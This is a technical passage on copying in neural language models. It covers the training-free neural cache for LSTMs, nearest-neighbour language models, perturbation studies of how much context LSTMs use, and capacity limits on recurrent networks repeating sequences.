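In December 2016, three months after the pointer sentinel model appeared, Grave and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published a copy module that needs no training. It works with an LSTM already trained to predict the next word. As the LSTM reads a new text, the module stores the LSTM's hidden states, and at each prediction it searches for earlier points with similar states. Grave and colleagues developed the module independently of the pointer sentinel model and presented it as a continuous version of Kuhn's cache.

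### Looking up similar states

After reading word x_i the LSTM is in state h_i, and the word that follows is x_{i+1}. The cache stores the two together as a pair, (h_i, x_{i+1}). To predict the next word at position t, it compares the present state h_t with every stored state and gives a word w the probability

p_cache(w) = (sum of exp(θ h_t · h_i) over pairs whose word is w) / (sum of exp(θ h_t · h_i) over all pairs)

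θ determines how much similarity counts. When θ is 0, every exponential is 1, so a word's probability is its share of the stored words, and the neural cache is a unigram cache. As θ increases, the probability concentrates on words that followed the most similar states. The final prediction is the usual mixture of the cache, with weight λ, and the LSTM's own prediction, with weight 1 − λ, where λ is the same for the whole text.

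In the running example, "mr. calloway said mr.", the cache holds three pairs. Suppose that the three stored states have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that the dot product of any two is 0. Suppose also that the present state, after the second "mr.", is identical to the state after the first. With θ = 2, the cache gives these probabilities:

| Stored state | Word that followed | Dot product with present state | Exponential | Cache probability |
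|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| after the first "mr." | calloway | 1 | 7.39 | 0.79 |
| after "calloway" | said | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| after "said" | mr. | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

Suppose the LSTM gives "calloway" a probability of 0.001 this time, as it might for a surname rare in its training text. With λ = 0.2, the mixture gives the word 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.79, or about 0.16. With θ = 0, which makes the cache a unigram cache, each stored word would get a third of the cache's probability, and the mixture would give "calloway" about 0.07. The loss on the word is 6.91 nats without a cache, 2.70 with the unigram cache and 1.84 with the neural cache.

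A bigram cache would do slightly better here, giving about 0.20, because "mr." matches exactly. The neural cache does better when the match is only approximate. For example, if "chairman" replaces the second "mr.", a bigram cache doesn't help, but an LSTM's state after "chairman" may well be similar to its state after "mr." If the dot product of those two states is 0.7 and the other two dot products are still 0, the neural cache gives "calloway" 0.67, and the mixture gives it about 0.13.

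Real states are neither identical nor at right angles, and their length is usually greater than 1. Each component of an LSTM's state lies between −1 and 1, and the states of these LSTMs had 1,024 components, so dot products can be large. Values of θ below 1 can therefore still separate close matches from poor ones. At θ = 0.3, for example, a difference of 10 in the dot product makes one stored word about 20 times as probable as another.

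Grave and colleagues also tried a version without a fixed λ, in which the vocabulary and the stored words share a single softmax. A word's score in it is

exp(h_t · o_w) + sum of exp(θ h_t · h_i + α) over pairs whose word is w

where o_w is the LSTM's output vector for w, and the constant α sets the cache's general weight. The cache's share then grows when there are close matches, much as a pointer's share grows when its scores beat the sentinel's. This version did slightly worse. On WikiText-2's validation text it reduced perplexity from 104.2 to 73.5, compared with 72.1 for the fixed λ. The competition that Merity and colleagues called crucial to their model was evidently of little use without training to adjust the scores.

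### Why the lookup works without training

The neural cache links each hidden state to the word that comes next, whereas the pointer model links it to the word the LSTM has just read. Grave and colleagues say this is why the pointer model, unlike the neural cache, has to learn a transformation between the present state and the past ones.

This is because an LSTM's ordinary prediction gives word w a probability proportional to exp(h_t · o_w), so training moves each state towards the output vectors of the words likely to come next. The states after the two mentions of "mr." should both be close to the vectors of surnames, and therefore fairly close to each other. The state after "calloway" has to predict a word such as "said". To get from "mr." to "calloway", the pointer's matrix W must learn to relate a state that predicts surnames to one that predicts verbs. The cache compares two states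 that predict surnames and then returns the word that followed the earlier one. Pairing each state with the next word thus supplies the one-position shift that an induction head gets from an earlier head.

This also means the cache matches contexts partly by what they lead the LSTM to predict. If the states after "mr." and "gen." are similar because both predict a surname, the cache will favour recent surnames after either title. This is useful, but it isn't strict prefix matching. *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR* (Verwimp, Pelemans and colleagues, 2018) gives an example closer to strict matching. In a Wikipedia article about the Chinese poet Du Fu, the neural cache gives "Fu" a much higher probability after "Du" than a unigram cache does. Even here, some of the difference may arise because the LSTM predicts a name in general.

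Because nothing in the cache has to be trained, making it large adds little computation. Grave and colleagues trained their LSTMs with backpropagation over 30 steps, then tried caches of 50 to 10,000 words and chose θ and λ on validation text. With a large enough cache, an LSTM trained this way could use a name mentioned 2,000 words earlier. The cache stored the name, so the LSTM did not have to carry it in its state and only had to reach similar states before the name's first appearance and before its repetition.

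### Results, and the comparison with a unigram cache

The gains on test text were large:

| Test text | LSTM alone | With neural cache | Gain per word (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penn Treebank | 82.3 | 72.1 | 0.13 |
| WikiText-2, 100 words | 99.3 | 81.6 | 0.20 |
| WikiText-2, 2,000 words | 99.3 | 68.9 | 0.37 |
| WikiText-103, 100 words | 48.7 | 44.8 | 0.08 |
| WikiText-103, 2,000 words | 48.7 | 40.8 | 0.18 |
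| text8 (Wikipedia) | 121.8 | 99.9 | 0.20 |

With 100 words of WikiText-2 to copy from, the neural cache gained 0.20 nats and the trained pointer gained 0.22. On the Penn Treebank, both gained 0.13. The two methods used different LSTMs, so small gaps between these figures mean little, but most of the pointer's benefit seems achievable without training a network to point.

The two WikiText datasets share their test articles, so the value of a cache can be compared with the value of more training text. The LSTM trained on 103 million words had a perplexity of 48.7 without a cache, far better than the 68.9 that the LSTM trained on 2 million words reached with a cache. The cache also helped the better-trained network about half as much. Goodman had found the same pattern with count-based caches.

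To separate the benefit of matching contexts from that of repeating recent words, Grave and colleagues compared the neural cache with a unigram cache on text8 and WikiText-103. They found that the neural cache could use a longer history. This is probably because word counts over a long history come to resemble the general word frequencies that the LSTM has already learned. The neural cache can give a distant word a high probability in one context and almost none in the next.

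Verwimp and colleagues give figures for a similar comparison on WikiText-2. They used a smaller LSTM, with 512 units, and each row of the table compares both caches on one trained network:

| Cache size | LSTM alone | Unigram cache | Neural cache |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 words | 97.6 | 87.9 | 81.1 |
| 2,000 words | 98.1 | 83.8 | 69.6 |

The unigram cache gained 0.10 nats per word with a cache of 100 words and 0.16 with 2,000. The neural cache gained 0.19 and 0.34, roughly twice as much. Jelinek and colleagues found a similar ratio between unigram caches and caches that match the preceding words exactly, as did Goodman. Neither Grave and colleagues nor Verwimp and colleagues ran an exact-matching cache on the same LSTM, so their results show that matching helps but not that comparing hidden states works better than comparing words.

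The neural cache doubled the gain on Wikipedia articles, but its advantage also depends on the text. Verwimp and colleagues tried both caches in a speech recogniser for Wall Street Journal text, using the LSTM to choose among candidate transcripts. On the validation text, perplexity fell from 176.9 to 170.5 with the unigram cache and to 168.8 with the neural cache. On the test recordings, the share of misrecognised words fell from 2.55% to 2.34% with the unigram cache, but only to 2.43% with the neural one. The data amounted to only about 8,000 words, and the caches contained the recogniser's own choices, including its errors.

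### A test where copying usually works, and one where it doesn't

LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of short passages from novels. It includes only passages whose last word people could guess after reading the whole passage, about 4.6 sentences on average, but not from the last sentence alone. On the development passages, the neural cache reduced the LSTM's perplexity from 4,088 to 138.

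On the control set, the same cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. The word to be predicted appears earlier in more than 83% of the development passages but in only 14% of the control passages, so favoring recent words was bound to help on the development set and likely to hurt on the control set.

The increase in loss on the control set indicates how much weight, λ, the model gave the cache. No word's loss can rise by more than −ln(1 − λ), the increase when the cache gives that word no probability. The average loss rose by 0.32 nats, so λ was at least 0.27. Verwimp and colleagues tuned the same kind of mixture for ordinary text on WikiText-2 and found that the best λ was 0.10 with a cache of 100 words and 0.15 with 2,000. Grave and colleagues suggested letting λ depend on the hidden state, which would make the model more like the pointer model, whose weight on copying is adjustable.

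The fall from 4,088 to 138 is the neural cache's most dramatic result, but it is weak evidence about matching. Grave, Joulin and Usunier report no unigram cache on this LSTM for LAMBADA, and any cache with a large λ should help a lot in a short passage that very probably contains the answer. An older five-gram model improved from 3,125 to 768 with an ordinary cache, but that cache's λ may have been much smaller, so the two improvements can't be compared closely.

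### What was already in the LSTM's states

Less than a year later, Merity and colleagues added the neural cache to the better-regularised LSTM from the previous section. The best settings were a cache of 2,000 words and a λ of 0.10 on the Penn Treebank, and 3,785 words and 0.13 on WikiText-2. The gains were smaller than those of Grave and colleagues but still substantial. Merity and colleagues took this as a sign that existing neural language models failed to "remember recently seen words effectively", since a module with no trained parts could improve them so easily.

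That conclusion is reasonable if it means that the LSTM copied less than would have been useful, but it doesn't follow that the LSTM copied nothing. A cache improves the prediction whenever it adds something to the LSTM's own copying, so the improvement doesn't measure how much the LSTM was already copying. Measuring that requires changing the earlier text and testing the LSTM without the cache, as the 2018 perturbation study did.

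The neural cache supports the claim that matching contexts improves prediction, and shows that ordinary training provides a good measure of similarity for finding those matches. The LSTMs learned only to predict the next word, but their states turned out to be similar in places where similar words followed. Grave and colleagues built the rest of the procedure outside the network, storing the pairs, comparing the states and mixing the retrieved words into the prediction. An LSTM has no obvious way to carry out such a search itself, because it doesn't keep its past states.

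### From recent words to a whole training text

The size of a cache that requires no training is limited mainly by the time it takes to search. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, removed the limit on length by storing every state since the start of the test text. Their method groups the stored states into 4,096 clusters, searches only the eight clusters nearest to the current state, and uses the 1,024 closest states it finds. On 10 million words of Wikipedia, the method took 540 seconds, compared with 637 for a neural cache limited to the last 10,000 words.

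The unbounded cache weights a stored word by the distance between states instead of their dot product. For states of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 h_t · h_i, so a Gaussian weight, exp(−distance² / 2θ²), equals a constant times exp(h_t · h_i / θ²). The constant cancels when the weights are divided by their total, which leaves the same weights as the neural cache, with 1/θ² in place of θ.

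The most useful comparison is between texts in their original order and texts whose sentences had been shuffled. The researchers trained a small LSTM on 2 million words of news from 2007 and tested it on 10 million words from other sources:

| Test text | LSTM alone | All earlier words, by count | Recent words, by state | All earlier words, by state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News from 2008, shuffled | 237.6 | 235.9 | 234.5 | 191.4 |
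| Wikipedia, in order | 1,003.2 | 609.4 | 316.5 | 337.4 |

In the shuffled news, neighbouring sentences came from unrelated stories, and recent words were almost useless. The unbounded cache still helped because it could find similar phrases anywhere in the earlier text. On news from 2007 itself, it reduced perplexity from 220.9 to 166.5. On Wikipedia, a cache of only the most recent words did slightly better than one of the whole history, which suggests most of the useful repetition was within an article.

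The very large Wikipedia gain also has a less interesting cause, which is that 5.5% of the Wikipedia words had never occurred in the LSTM's training text. These tests kept rare words instead of replacing them with a marker, and the LSTM could give the unseen ones only a tiny uniform probability until a cache had stored them. A NIPS 2017 reviewer complained that the submitted paper did not compare the new method with the 2016 neural cache. The published version includes that comparison, without which it would be hard to tell what the longer history contributed.

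*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) then moved the store from the text being read to the training text. Its nearest-neighbour language model runs a trained transformer over its training text once and stores a vector for each context, together with the word that followed. At test time it retrieves the 1,024 nearest contexts and mixes the words that followed them into the model's ordinary prediction, as the neural cache does. With 103 million stored contexts from WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the transformer had already been trained on all of those examples.

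One of their examples shows how specific the match can be. In a test passage about the Natives, a New Zealand rugby team that toured in 1888–89, "a significant impact on the" is followed by "development". Several training passages contain "impact on the", followed by words such as "district" and "game". The model put 0.998 of the retrieved probability on a passage about a captain of the same team, in which "development" came next. The transformer alone had given that word a probability of 0.124. A trigram cache would have treated all these passages alike. On the validation text, mixing in an n-gram model, which matches exact words, improved perplexity by about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for nearest neighbours.

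Later work complicates the explanation that these gains come from finding similar contexts. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced the millions of stored contexts with a second output layer that had one learned vector per vocabulary token. Like the nearest-neighbour search, this layer used a representation from slightly earlier in the transformer's last layer. It kept more than half of the gain without retrieving anything. This objection is weaker against a neural cache of recent words, because a fixed output layer has no information about which words the current article has used.

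Khandelwal and colleagues had argued that nearest neighbours were especially helpful for rare patterns, but *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) reports that they often fail to improve the prediction of rare words. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found that even when retrieval finds the right passages, nearest-neighbour language models still fail at questions that require combining several pieces of information.

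### Little left for the cache in a transformer

A minor result in the 2019 paper is the most relevant to the history of induction heads. Khandelwal and colleagues also gave their transformer the original neural cache, which stores recent words from the test text, and perplexity fell only from 18.65 to 18.27. That is a gain of 0.02 nats per word, compared with 0.18 for the LSTM of Grave and colleagues on the same dataset. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that the gain was small "perhaps because self-attentive language models can learn to perform such queries". Elsewhere they state more firmly that transformers can learn to copy recent words through attention, and they connect this with the declining popularity of caches.

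The idea that transformers learn to do what a neural cache does was published two years before the first induction-head paper. But Khandelwal and colleagues did not look for the attention heads responsible or test the idea by ablation. The comparison behind the idea is also loose, because their transformer was much stronger than the 2016 LSTM, and a cache might improve any stronger model less.

The cache helps more recent transformers even less. Godey and Artzi added a neural cache to three models with 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity did not change to two decimal places in the two models where some or all layers could attend to the whole text. In the third, where each layer could attend only to the last 256 tokens, perplexity fell from 9.65 to 9.63. The best λ was never above 0.002.

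The result for the short-window model makes the usual explanation less certain. Information can travel further than 256 tokens by passing through several layers, but if attention were the only reason transformers gain nothing from a cache, the cache should have helped more when attention was restricted. A transformer's final states may also be a poor basis for matching. Godey and Artzi compared those states, but Khandelwal and colleagues had found that nearest-neighbour retrieval gained about twice as much when it used a representation from just before the last feed-forward step. A copy module trained together with the model did improve all three transformers. The neural cache's failure to help them is therefore only weak evidence that they were already copying as well as they could.

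## What an LSTM copies without help: the 2018 perturbation study

In 2018, Khandelwal and colleagues at Stanford tested how much an LSTM copies without a cache. They changed the text before a word and measured how much worse the LSTM predicted that word.

The 2018 study used the well-regularised LSTM of Merity, Keskar and Socher, which has three layers and no copy module. It trained the model on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2 and averaged the results over three random starting points. On unaltered validation text, the model's perplexity was 59.1 on the Penn Treebank and 67.3 on WikiText-2. The study altered the context only at test time, so any change in loss came from the input and not from a difference in training.

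### How much of the text the LSTM uses

The simplest alteration was to give the LSTM only the last n tokens before the word it had to predict, with n ranging from 5 to 1,000. Perplexity came within about 1% of its full-context value at 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2, which is why the study is usually summarized as showing that an LSTM uses about 200 tokens. Changing the network size, dropout rate or number of backpropagation steps changed the perplexity but not the general pattern. With the default settings, training errors travelled back through only about 70 tokens, so the LSTM kept information for longer than that.

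The amount of useful context varied with the type of word. Context more than 50 tokens back barely helped the model predict words with at least 800 occurrences in the training text, while context more than 200 tokens back still helped it predict rarer words. For determiners such as "the", the last 10 tokens were enough.

To find out whether word order mattered too, Khandelwal and colleagues gave the LSTM 300 tokens of context and shuffled or reversed part of it. Scrambling a 20-token stretch hurt predictions a lot when the stretch came directly before the predicted word, but very little when it began more than 20 tokens back. Scrambling everything beyond a given point stopped having any effect when that point was 50 tokens back. Replacing those distant words with a random passage from the training text still raised the loss, so beyond 50 tokens the LSTM apparently used which words had occurred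 but not their order.

Prefix matching continues A B … A with B by using the fact that B came straight after A, and shuffling destroys that information. If the LSTM often relied on matches more than 50 tokens back, shuffling should have hurt its predictions. However, the measured loss is an average over all words, and most words have no useful distant match. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports that shuffling context more than 50 tokens away also barely changed transformers' predictions. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in transformers, so a nearly unchanged average loss can't rule out matching.

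Breaking the average down by type of word can reveal such effects. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a transformer that could take in 8,192 tokens of a book. Shuffling text more than 2,000 tokens back had no notable effect on overall perplexity. But it made the model worse at predicting words that had occurred only in the shuffled part, and at predicting the later pieces of split words, such as "cade" and "ro" in "Trocadero". Khandelwal and colleagues give no such breakdown for shuffling, so their LSTM may occasionally have matched distant phrases.

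### Removing the earlier mention

To test copying, Khandelwal and colleagues sorted the words the LSTM had to predict into three groups. Near words had occurred in the last 50 tokens. Far words had occurred in the 300-token context, but only more than 50 tokens back. The remaining words had not occurred in the context.

They then deleted every earlier occurrence of the word to be predicted and left the rest of the context alone. In the running example, this turns "mr. calloway said mr." into "mr. said mr." For comparison, they also deleted everything more than 50 tokens back. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity rose by these amounts:

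| | Earlier occurrences deleted | All distant text deleted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Near words | almost 9% | about 3.5% |
| Far words | 2% | 12% |

For near words, deleting a single word or a few copies of it did more harm than deleting 250 tokens of distant text. Copying would explain this, but it could also be because nearby text generally matters more than distant text, or because a deletion leaves a broken sentence close to the prediction.

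To check whether broken grammar was responsible, Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the earlier occurrences, instead of deleting them, with either the unknown-word marker or a word with the same part of speech and a similar frequency. Perplexity on near words rose by up to 14%, more than with deletion. If broken grammar had been the main problem, a grammatical substitute should have done less damage.

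"Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away" attributes the result to the substitute confusing the model. More specifically, the LSTM may be copying the substitute. If "smith" replaces "calloway" earlier in the text, so that the model sees "mr. smith said mr.", an LSTM that copies would favour "smith" and give "calloway" a lower probability. The substitute's probability would have tested this, but the paper reports only the loss on the original word.

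The average of 9% probably understates how much the LSTM copied when copying was useful. The near group includes words like "the", which has nearly always occurred in the last 50 tokens and which the LSTM can often predict from grammar. A 9% increase in perplexity is about 0.09 nats per word. If, for illustration, three quarters of the near words were unaffected, the others would have lost about 0.34 nats on average, which raises their perplexity by about 40%. A separate result for names would have been more informative.

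For words that had appeared earlier only in the distant context, Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the LSTM relies on a rough sense of the topic and doesn't copy specific words. Their results support a weaker conclusion. Deleting the earlier occurrences raised the loss by 0.02 nats, about a sixth of the 0.11-nat increase from deleting all the distant text. That is a large share for one or a few words out of 250. But replacing those words did no more harm than deleting them, so there is no sign that the LSTM copied the replacements.

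The study also has no control for this comparison, since it doesn't measure the effect of deleting an equal number of other words from the same region. Sun and colleagues added that control in their transformer experiments. They deleted distant occurrences of the words to be predicted, and in a separate run deleted the same number of random tokens. They concluded that the transformer retained some information about which words had occurred more than 2,000 tokens back. If the word had also occurred more recently, deleting the distant copies made no difference.

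### Copying a word and continuing a phrase

The deletion test isolates cause and effect by changing only the earlier mention, so knowledge from training can't explain the rise in loss. The near-word results are good evidence that a network trained only to predict the next word learns to copy without a copy module. They came three years before the first induction-head paper.

These results don't show how the LSTM copies or which units it uses. Deleting "calloway" would hurt an LSTM that finds an earlier "mr." and predicts the word that followed it, but it would equally hurt one that makes recent names more probable, as a unigram cache does. To separate the two, the experimenters could have kept "calloway" and changed the "mr." before it. The test also covers only single words in ordinary English, so it doesn't show whether the LSTM could continue a long phrase or recall a whole repeated list.

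Sun and colleagues came closer to testing phrases. They pasted a copy of the passage the model was about to predict into an earlier part of the book. Their transformers gave the passage a very low perplexity if the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but no longer benefited if it was more than 2,000 tokens back. Olsson and colleagues later used similar repetitions, but with random sequences instead of passages from books.

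Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, tested models on cases where matching should help. He searched documents for rare pairs of tokens that occur twice and measured the loss on the second token of the repeated pair. He left out pairs whose first token had reappeared in between with a different continuation. One of the models was a gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network that, like an LSTM, has a fixed-size state. Brösamle replaced the earlier pair with random tokens to measure how much the network had relied on it.

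Even at the longest distances tested, the gated DeltaNet's loss was 0.7 nats lower with the earlier pair in place, which roughly doubles the probability of the correct token. Its performance declined sharply with distance, whereas an ordinary transformer's stayed good. The benefit is far larger than the 0.02 nats for the LSTM's far words, but the comparison is only rough because Brösamle's networks were much newer and larger, and he selected tokens that are unusually easy to copy. He also replaced both tokens of the pair, so his test doesn't separate matching from a general preference for words that have occurred before.

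### Text unlike the training text

An LSTM trained on normal English may do badly on altered text simply because it never learned to handle it. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measured losses as "upper bounds", which training on altered text would probably lower. Cutting the context to 13 tokens raised their LSTM's perplexity by 25%, whereas in a 2017 study by Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio, an LSTM limited to 13 tokens was only about 8% worse than one with unlimited context. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the gap to training, since Chelba's group trained their network with the short context.

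O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, examined the problem systematically in transformers. For each way of altering distant text, they trained a new model on text altered that way and measured how much of the benefit of the extra context was lost. For comparison, they also trained a model on ordinary text and altered its context only at test time, as in the 2018 study.

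The two methods sometimes gave very different results. Deleting every distant word except the nouns removed only 20% of the benefit for the next 256 tokens when the model had been trained on such text. Deleting the same words only at test time did much more damage. With mild shuffling, such as rearranging words within groups of three, the model performed reasonably well even without special training.

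The 2018 results on deleted words therefore need more caution than those on shuffled words. Deleting content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for deleting the same number of random words. Much of that 65% could come from the LSTM predicting poorly on strange text. The 12% increase for far words may also be too high, because it was measured by cutting off everything before the last 50 tokens.

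Testing whether an ordinary LSTM uses an earlier mention when it is present requires changing the input of an already trained network. Retraining would not have been a better test, because a network trained on text without repeated words would learn to predict them by other means, and its loss would measure how useful those means are. The caveat affects the size of the 9% more than the conclusion that the LSTM copied, especially as replacing the earlier mention with a grammatical substitute did more damage than deleting it.

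### What the cache adds, and for which words

Khandelwal and colleagues also compared the LSTM with and without the neural cache. The cache held the last 500 words on the Penn Treebank and 3,875 on WikiText-2. This time the LSTM read all the preceding text, not just 300 tokens. Removing the cache raised perplexity by these amounts:

| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Near words | 22% | 32% |
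| Far words | 28% | 53% |

The cache helped far words more, as one would expect if the LSTM had trouble copying them, but it also helped near words a great deal. On the Penn Treebank, removing the cache raised the loss on near words by 0.20 nats, whereas deleting their earlier occurrences had raised it by only 0.09 for the LSTM alone. For far words, the increases were 0.25 and 0.02. The conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the LSTM seems to have copied nearby words much less than would have been useful, and distant words hardly at all.

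The cache made the model worse at predicting words that were new to the context, as usually happens with a fixed λ. These made up about 36% of the words in Penn Treebank and 20% in WikiText-2.

In the successful examples printed in the paper, the cache put most of its weight on a single word, such as "calloway" after "mr." or "Fortuna" after "La" in an article about a storm. Each name had followed the same word at its earlier mention, so a bigram cache would have found it too. In one of the failures, where the next word after "hidden there for about two" was "hours", the cache spread its weight thinly over many wrong words. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore suggested letting the model ignore the cache when no single word gets much more weight than the others. The pointer model already had a similar option in its sentinel.

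### Forgotten words and unused words

The LSTM may copy so little from far back because its state no longer contains the word, or because the network hasn't learned to use what the state contains. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) provide some evidence on both possibilities in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They studied LSTM auto-encoders, in which one LSTM (the encoder) reads a sentence and a second (the decoder) tries to reproduce it from the encoder's final state. They then trained separate classifiers to recover facts about the sentence from that state alone.

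Given the state and two words from the sentence, a classifier could tell which word came first in up to 91% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given an average of the word vectors instead of the state reached 70%, even though the average contains no information about order, because some words usually come before others in English. Another classifier judged whether a given word had occurred in the sentence, and its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the sentence's length. None of the sentences had more than 70 words, so an LSTM plausibly loses many individual words over 200 tokens.

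These networks were trained to reproduce their input, though, which strongly favours retaining every word, whereas training a language model favours retaining a word only if it helps with later predictions. Adi and colleagues also tested a recurrent network trained to predict neighbouring sentences, a task somewhat closer to language modelling. Shuffling the words of a sentence made its length, content and word order harder to recover from that network's state, but made little difference for the auto-encoders.

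The largest auto-encoder's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text, fell from 32.5 to 8.2 on shuffled sentences. Its state still contained much of the information about the words and their order, but the decoder had learned to produce normal English and used that information poorly.

Daniluk and colleagues added attention to their LSTMs, and it too mostly used only the last five positions. They had suspected that each output vector was overloaded, since it was used to find a past position, pass on its content and predict the next word. Splitting the vector into three parts, one for each use, lowered perplexity, but the attention still mostly stayed on recent positions.

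On the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word in a story, their attention helped more with prepositions than with names. The plain LSTM chose the right name 52.3% of the time, and the three versions with attention scored between 52.8% and 53.8%. On prepositions, which depend mostly on the words close by, accuracy rose from 78.6% to between 80.3% and 81.3%. Adding an ordinary cache to an older count-based model raised its accuracy on names from 39.0% to 43.9% but lowered it on prepositions from 76.8% to 67.9%. The cache supplied the kind of copying that these attention networks had largely failed to learn, although the count-based model was weaker and so had more room to improve on names.

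## Can recurrent networks repeat an arbitrary sequence?

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An LSTM has no attention heads, but researchers can still measure how much better it predicts a list the second time the list appears. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) did this with lists of nouns in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*.

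### A list read twice

In their test, the model reads a short story in which Mary writes down a list such as "county, muscle, vapor", does something else for a while, and then reads a list again. Repeat surprisal is the average loss on the nouns in the second list as a percentage of the average loss on those in the first, excluding each list's opening noun. A value of 100% means the first list did not help the model predict the second. Suppose the nouns in the first list had an average loss of 12 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 4,100 for each noun. A repeat surprisal of 88% would raise that probability to about 1 in 1,500 in the second list, and one of 2% would raise it to 0.85.

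Some of the lists contain related nouns and others arbitrary ones. After "robin, sparrow, heron", a model could predict the second list better just by expecting more birds. But "device" and "singer" don't suggest "picture", so if a model predicts "picture" better the second time, it has probably retained something of the first list. To help narrow down what it retained, another version of the second list has the same nouns in a new order, and a third has new nouns, to check whether second lists are easier in general.

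The commas make this test harder. A comma follows nearly every noun in the list, so when the latest token is the comma after "county", a bigram cache would spread its probability over all the nouns that had followed commas. It would do about equally well on a repeated list and a shuffled one. To benefit from the order, a model has to match at least "county" and the comma together.

Armeni and colleagues tested an LSTM of the same three-layer design as in the 2018 perturbation study and a 12-layer transformer, both trained on WikiText-103. They also tested GPT-2, a transformer of similar size that OpenAI had trained on about 8 million web documents. With ten arbitrary nouns and 26 tokens between the lists, the transformers had these repeat surprisals:

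| | Same order | Shuffled | New nouns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| WikiText-103 transformer | 88% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-2 repeated the list of nouns almost perfectly. It did about as well with ten nouns as with three, and with 435 tokens between the list and its repetition as with 26.

With 26 tokens between the lists, the LSTM's loss fell only if the nouns were related, and then by just 5%. The new nouns in that condition came from a different category, so the LSTM may have been expecting more words of the same kind. When Armeni and colleagues cut the text between the lists to four tokens, the loss on arbitrary nouns fell by 5% for lists of three and 4% for lists of five. For related nouns, it fell by 12% for lists of three and 5% for lists of ten. Shuffling made little difference in any of these cases. The LSTM apparently retained a little information about which words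 had occurred, but nothing that would let it continue the list in order.

Comparing the LSTM with GPT-2 exaggerates the difference between the architectures, because GPT-2 was trained on far more text. The WikiText-103 transformer is a fairer comparison, and its loss on the repeated list fell by 12%. Smaller transformers with one or three layers, trained on the same text, were as insensitive to order as the LSTM.

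Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, give a likely reason for the weak result on WikiText-103. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture on either that dataset or 10 billion tokens of web text. The average share of attention that induction heads gave to the token after an earlier match was 0.0024 with WikiText-103 and 0.05 with the web text. Ablating the induction heads eliminated the models' tendency to continue a list in its original order.

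### The gap was visible in 2020

Armeni and colleagues published their paper in October 2022 and cite the induction-head work as concurrent. Their results, like those of the later experiments below, show what LSTMs could do, but not what anyone knew in 2021.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained both at OpenAI on the same amount of text from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training data, with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they predicted later tokens less well.

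Two years later, Olsson and colleagues called this fall in loss from early to late positions "in-context learning". Five of the 2020 paper's ten authors, including Kaplan and McCandlish, also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that a transformer learns short-range patterns before longer-range ones during training. They did not investigate how the transformers used the extra text, so their comparison shows that LSTMs used distant context less well, but not that copying was the reason.

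### How much a fixed-size state can hold

An LSTM's fixed-size state limits exact copying. There are V^n strings of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, so recording which one occurred takes n log₂ V bits. For example, a four-letter alphabet has 64 three-letter strings, so recording one takes 6 bits.

Suppose a network's state has only 5 bits, so it can take 32 values. Some of the 64 strings must then leave the network in the same state. Its later output depends only on that state, so it produces the same copy for all of those strings, and the copy can be right for only one of them. The network therefore copies at most 32 of the 64 strings correctly.

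Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, state this as a theorem. If a network has |S| possible states and the string consists of L random tokens from an alphabet of size D, it fails to copy the string with a probability of at least

1 − |S| / D^L

A recurrent network needs a state of at least L log₂ D − 1 bits to copy more than half of all strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols. Adding parameters or doing more computation at each step doesn't lower this requirement.

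A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings. Their construction finds the earlier occurrence of the last n tokens and outputs the token that followed it, as an n-gram cache does. It can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the string. For a string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n. With 300 random letters, an alphabet of 26 and n = 5, it is under 0.8%.

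A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information, but that limit can't explain the LSTM's failure on Mary's list. Ten nouns from the LSTM's vocabulary of 267,735 words take about 180 bits to store. A single hidden state of 1,840 numbers, at 32 bits each, holds 58,880 bits. Even if only a small part of that capacity is usable, the LSTM probably had enough space and had not learned to use it to repeat a list.

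### Training networks to copy

Training a network only to copy shows more directly what it can learn. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to read a random string of letters, followed by a marker, and then reproduce the string. They compared transformers with an LSTM and with Mamba, a state-space model. State-space models are recurrent networks whose simpler state updates allow fast parallel training. The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters, and the LSTM had 40 million because larger LSTMs were too hard to train.

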